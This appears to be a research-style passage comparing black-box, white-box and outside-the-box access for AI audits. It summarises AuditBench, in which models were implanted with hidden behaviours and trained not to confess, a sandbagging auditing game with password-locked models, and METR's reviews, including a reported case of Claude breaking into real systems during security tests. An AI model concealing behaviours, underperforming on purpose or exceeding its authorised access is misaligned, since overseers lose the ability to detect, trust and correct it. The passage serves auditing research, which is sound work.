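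Casper and colleagues also consider explanations unreliable when they are based only on black-box access, partly because a model's account of its own decisions often doesn't match the real reasons. This is the weakest premise in their argument when stated this generally, because comparing matched prompts can at least show which features change an answer.

This shows only that black-box audits are limited. The conclusion also requires evidence that more access would overcome those limits, which differs for white-box and outside-the-box access.

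White-box access should help auditors find failures because gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the reply. A program can use the gradients to search for an attack instead of trying variations at random, and it often finds gibberish that no person would think to write. Auditors can also attack the activations directly. Any text that causes a failure does so by changing activations, so a model that withstands direct changes to them offers more assurance than one that withstands a list of prompts. In 2024 the evidence for this came from image models. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden, since training on a few harmful examples may be enough to bring them back.

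A more ambitious claim is that studying activations could provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could determine from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence, because the model can't use information that its activations don't contain. In practice, though, when a user has just stated their politics, the activations will nearly always contain that information, whether or not the model uses it.

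Outside-the-box access can help auditors even if they don't understand the network at all. Auditors who know the results of a company's internal tests can spend their time on what those tests left out. If they know that an unrepresentative group of people rated the training examples, they know which biases to look for. Researchers who searched public training datasets have found abusive material that earlier checks missed. Records also show whether the developer knew about a problem and how it responded.

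The earlier example, where a fictional framing works much better on fraud requests than on weapon requests, shows the difference between the two kinds of access.

| Possible cause | What white-box access adds | What outside-the-box access adds |
|---|---|---|
| A guardrail blocks the weapon replies | The auditor can run the model without it | Logs of what the guardrail blocked |
| Safety training covered weapon stories but not fraud stories | Signs that the model represents the two requests differently | A count of each kind of training example |
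| A harmless phrase makes the fraud request look acceptable | A test that changes the activations linked to the phrase | A search for the phrase in the training data |
| The judge applies different standards | Nothing | The developer's own scores, if it used another judge |

The training data would be more direct evidence about the second cause than any measurement of activations. To check for the last cause, the auditor mainly needs to reread the replies.

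*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum that an audit needs, because it produces concrete evidence about the system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong a claim for models that can recognise a test.

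### A comparison on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on models with known faults. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. The team then trained all of them not to confess. One model in each pair learned this only from examples of discreet replies, while the other also learned from confessions marked as bad, which made it harder to audit.

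The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it investigated one model and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 896 runs per configuration. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
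|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| One of three special ways of prompting, which it had to operate itself | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts the target's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
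| A helper model that gets the target to continue plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |

The three best tools use the same special prompting methods as the second row, but a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

These tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but a chat window doesn't offer them. Someone testing a commercial chatbot through its website is closest to the agent in the first row.

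The white-box tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and a model trained to describe activations in words. Whether they helped depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide it.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 |
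| Conversations | Good examples only | About 0 |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 |

Over all 56 models, these effects roughly cancel out. But the average includes steering towards honesty, which did 13 points worse than plain chat. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged about three points better than plain chat, still far behind the best black-box tools.

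The lead of the black-box tools also depends on the targets. Having the model continue plain text worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Those documents described the models' own behaviour, so the tool may be reproducing the descriptions. An accidental fault in a commercial model won't usually come with a written description. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and examples of bad confessions, none of the 12 added tools beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

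AuditBench is good evidence that access to a model's activations doesn't automatically help an auditor. But it is a limited test of the 2024 argument, because the agent couldn't use gradient-based attacks, fine-tune the targets or see their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely, and that their main results come from a single base model.

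### Why evidence goes unused

Some tools revealed the right evidence and still didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Leaving aside the chance of finding the behaviour some other way, an auditor's success with a tool is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{found})=P(\text{uses the tool})\times P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{use})\times P(\text{right conclusion}\mid\text{evidence})$$

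Suppose a tool reveals useful evidence 90% of the time when it is used. If the auditor uses it in a third of investigations and draws the right conclusion from that evidence half the time, the tool leads to the answer in only 15% of investigations, though a study that tested the tool alone would report 90%.

The agent had trouble at each step. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper models improved results largely by doing these steps for it.

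Misleading evidence also used up the agent's time. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents with transcripts from the automated audit questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but they found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for plain chat. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of studying a model's internals, and AuditBench suggests that black-box evidence can have a similar effect.

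Accurate evidence doesn't always suggest the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder provided a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

Haiku 4.5 is far from the best model now available, and a more capable investigator might do better. Until someone repeats the comparison with stronger agents or human experts, the results show only what this agent could learn with the tools, not the most that anyone could learn with them.

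### Naming a behaviour and explaining a failure

An AuditBench investigator starts without knowing what is wrong and has to search a huge range of possibilities, whereas someone studying uneven resistance usually starts with a known failure and needs to find its cause.

A tool can be good for finding failures and poor for explaining them, or the reverse. Sending thousands of varied prompts is a good way to find strange behaviour, but thousands more examples of a known failure may not reveal its cause. A sparse autoencoder might be too noisy for finding unknown failures but still help explain a known one when a researcher can compare one refused prompt with one successful attack.

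AuditBench scores whether an agent identifies a model's behaviour, not whether it explains the cause. Four models favour Anthropic's researchers and acquired that behaviour through different training. An agent that correctly reports the favouritism gets full marks without having to say which training its target received or what in the network produces the behaviour.

Finding a behaviour can still give a clue to its cause. When the agent made these models write the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as employees of different companies, asked the same questions as each, and exposed the favouritism. It did this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with the weaker training against confession, while none of the white-box tools helped. The invented users probably came from the training material, so the agent had used a black-box method to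 recover information that an auditor would normally get from outside-the-box access.

White-box tools can also provide leads. On one model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools that used helper models.

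### Models that hide what they can do

A model that hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team of auditors could detect sandbagging. An opposing team trained five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

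The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

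Black-box methods had mostly worked in an easier practice game but failed in the final game, partly because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. This made their deliberate mistakes look like a real lack of ability.

Probes, which require access to a model's internals, did better than black-box methods on one sandbagging model, correctly indicating deception on many of its tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

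The most effective method was further training. Training on a single correct demonstration of how to answer a test question made every sandbagger show its full ability on that test. Demonstrations from other tests didn't work. But the training also raised the scores of some harmless models. If it raised the scores of both sandbaggers and one of the three harmless models, for example, one in three of the models whose scores rose would be harmless.

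This matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score is the better estimate either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for that purpose. They also warn that a hidden ability may be easier to restore in models with a password than in models that hide it for reasons of their own. The study had ten models across both games and one team of auditors, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

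A company could offer this kind of training through an API, without showing auditors a single weight or activation.

### What company records can change

The evidence on outside-the-box access comes mostly from real reviews rather than controlled experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. One review, published in October 2026, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, which contained material that the public version left out.

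In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, though they called this a best guess. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training.

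The extra information therefore changed the reasons for the conclusion more than the conclusion itself. Those reasons matter for the next model, because a limit on capabilities may disappear as models improve. The comparison wasn't controlled, since no separate group of reviewers judged only the public version.

Company information can also help when evaluators don't have enough hard tests. In June 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks (METR, 2026). The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, as was a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

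More documents don't always settle the matter, though. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic supplied non-public material for this review too, but METR found that Anthropic's report didn't support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey about use of the model and counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

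Preparing records for an outside reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

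### What evaluators receive in 2026

In some cases, outside evaluators now get considerably more access than Casper and colleagues described in 2024. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared some non-public information, such as how they used these models internally.

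Reviewers of written reports use other kinds of evidence. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. For a similar review in March 2026, it again received non-public material, including passages missing from the public report (METR, 2026).

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto their conclusions. Boero describes a real change from the earlier terms, which METR had agreed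 to before the announcement and which applied to the review published later that month.

The terms of three reviews from autumn 2026 show how much access can vary, even between the same two organisations. The first row describes METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Review | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview | Could review and edit it |
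| Misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but couldn't stop METR from disclosing that it had done so |

The November review had the most access but gives readers the least evidence they can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers now have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence instead of Anthropic's.

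The same access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on one point. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access didn't remove the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

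Most of this access depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter are expected to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. They are also expected to provide adequate access, which may include activations and gradients where appropriate. The terms "adequate" and "appropriate" leave companies considerable room to decide what an evaluator needs.

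### Secrecy and partial access

Companies have two main reasons to limit access. Someone could steal or leak the weights, which would let others run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators could also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or how much computing power it uses. Anthropic gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding some information from the public.

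Casper and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. AI auditors could work on a company's premises, so the weights would never leave its servers. Employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside legal rules, a company may not be able to hold auditors to its safeguards as firmly as it can its own staff.

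On-site work protects the weights better than it protects trade secrets, because an evaluator can still learn a training method and publish it. The redactions in METR's November assessment address this by limiting what the public learns. Anthropic said they were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but redactions also mean the company being assessed can withhold the evidence behind a criticism.

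Partial access is the usual compromise. A company could let auditors run almost any analysis on its servers without letting them copy the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. Designing it safely is difficult, because harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights. Suppose an auditor can see an activation $x$ and its product with a weight, $wx$. If $x=2$ and $wx=0.6$, then

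$$w=\frac{wx}{x}=\frac{0.6}{2}=0.3$$

An auditor who collected enough of these pairs could reconstruct part of the model. A small sample of the weights might be safer to share. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting a company object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Under another proposal, auditors develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the tests on the real ones.

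The kind of partial access an auditor gets should depend on the question. To explain uneven refusals, it would help to have a fixed version of the system, a log of which component refused each request, a way to run the model with the guardrail off, and counts of the safety-training examples by topic and framing. A company could supply all of these without revealing any weights, although the counts might be commercially sensitive. To test an explanation such as LOCA's, an auditor would also need to change activations while the model runs, which requires something close to de facto white-box access.

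Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access, according to EconoTimes.
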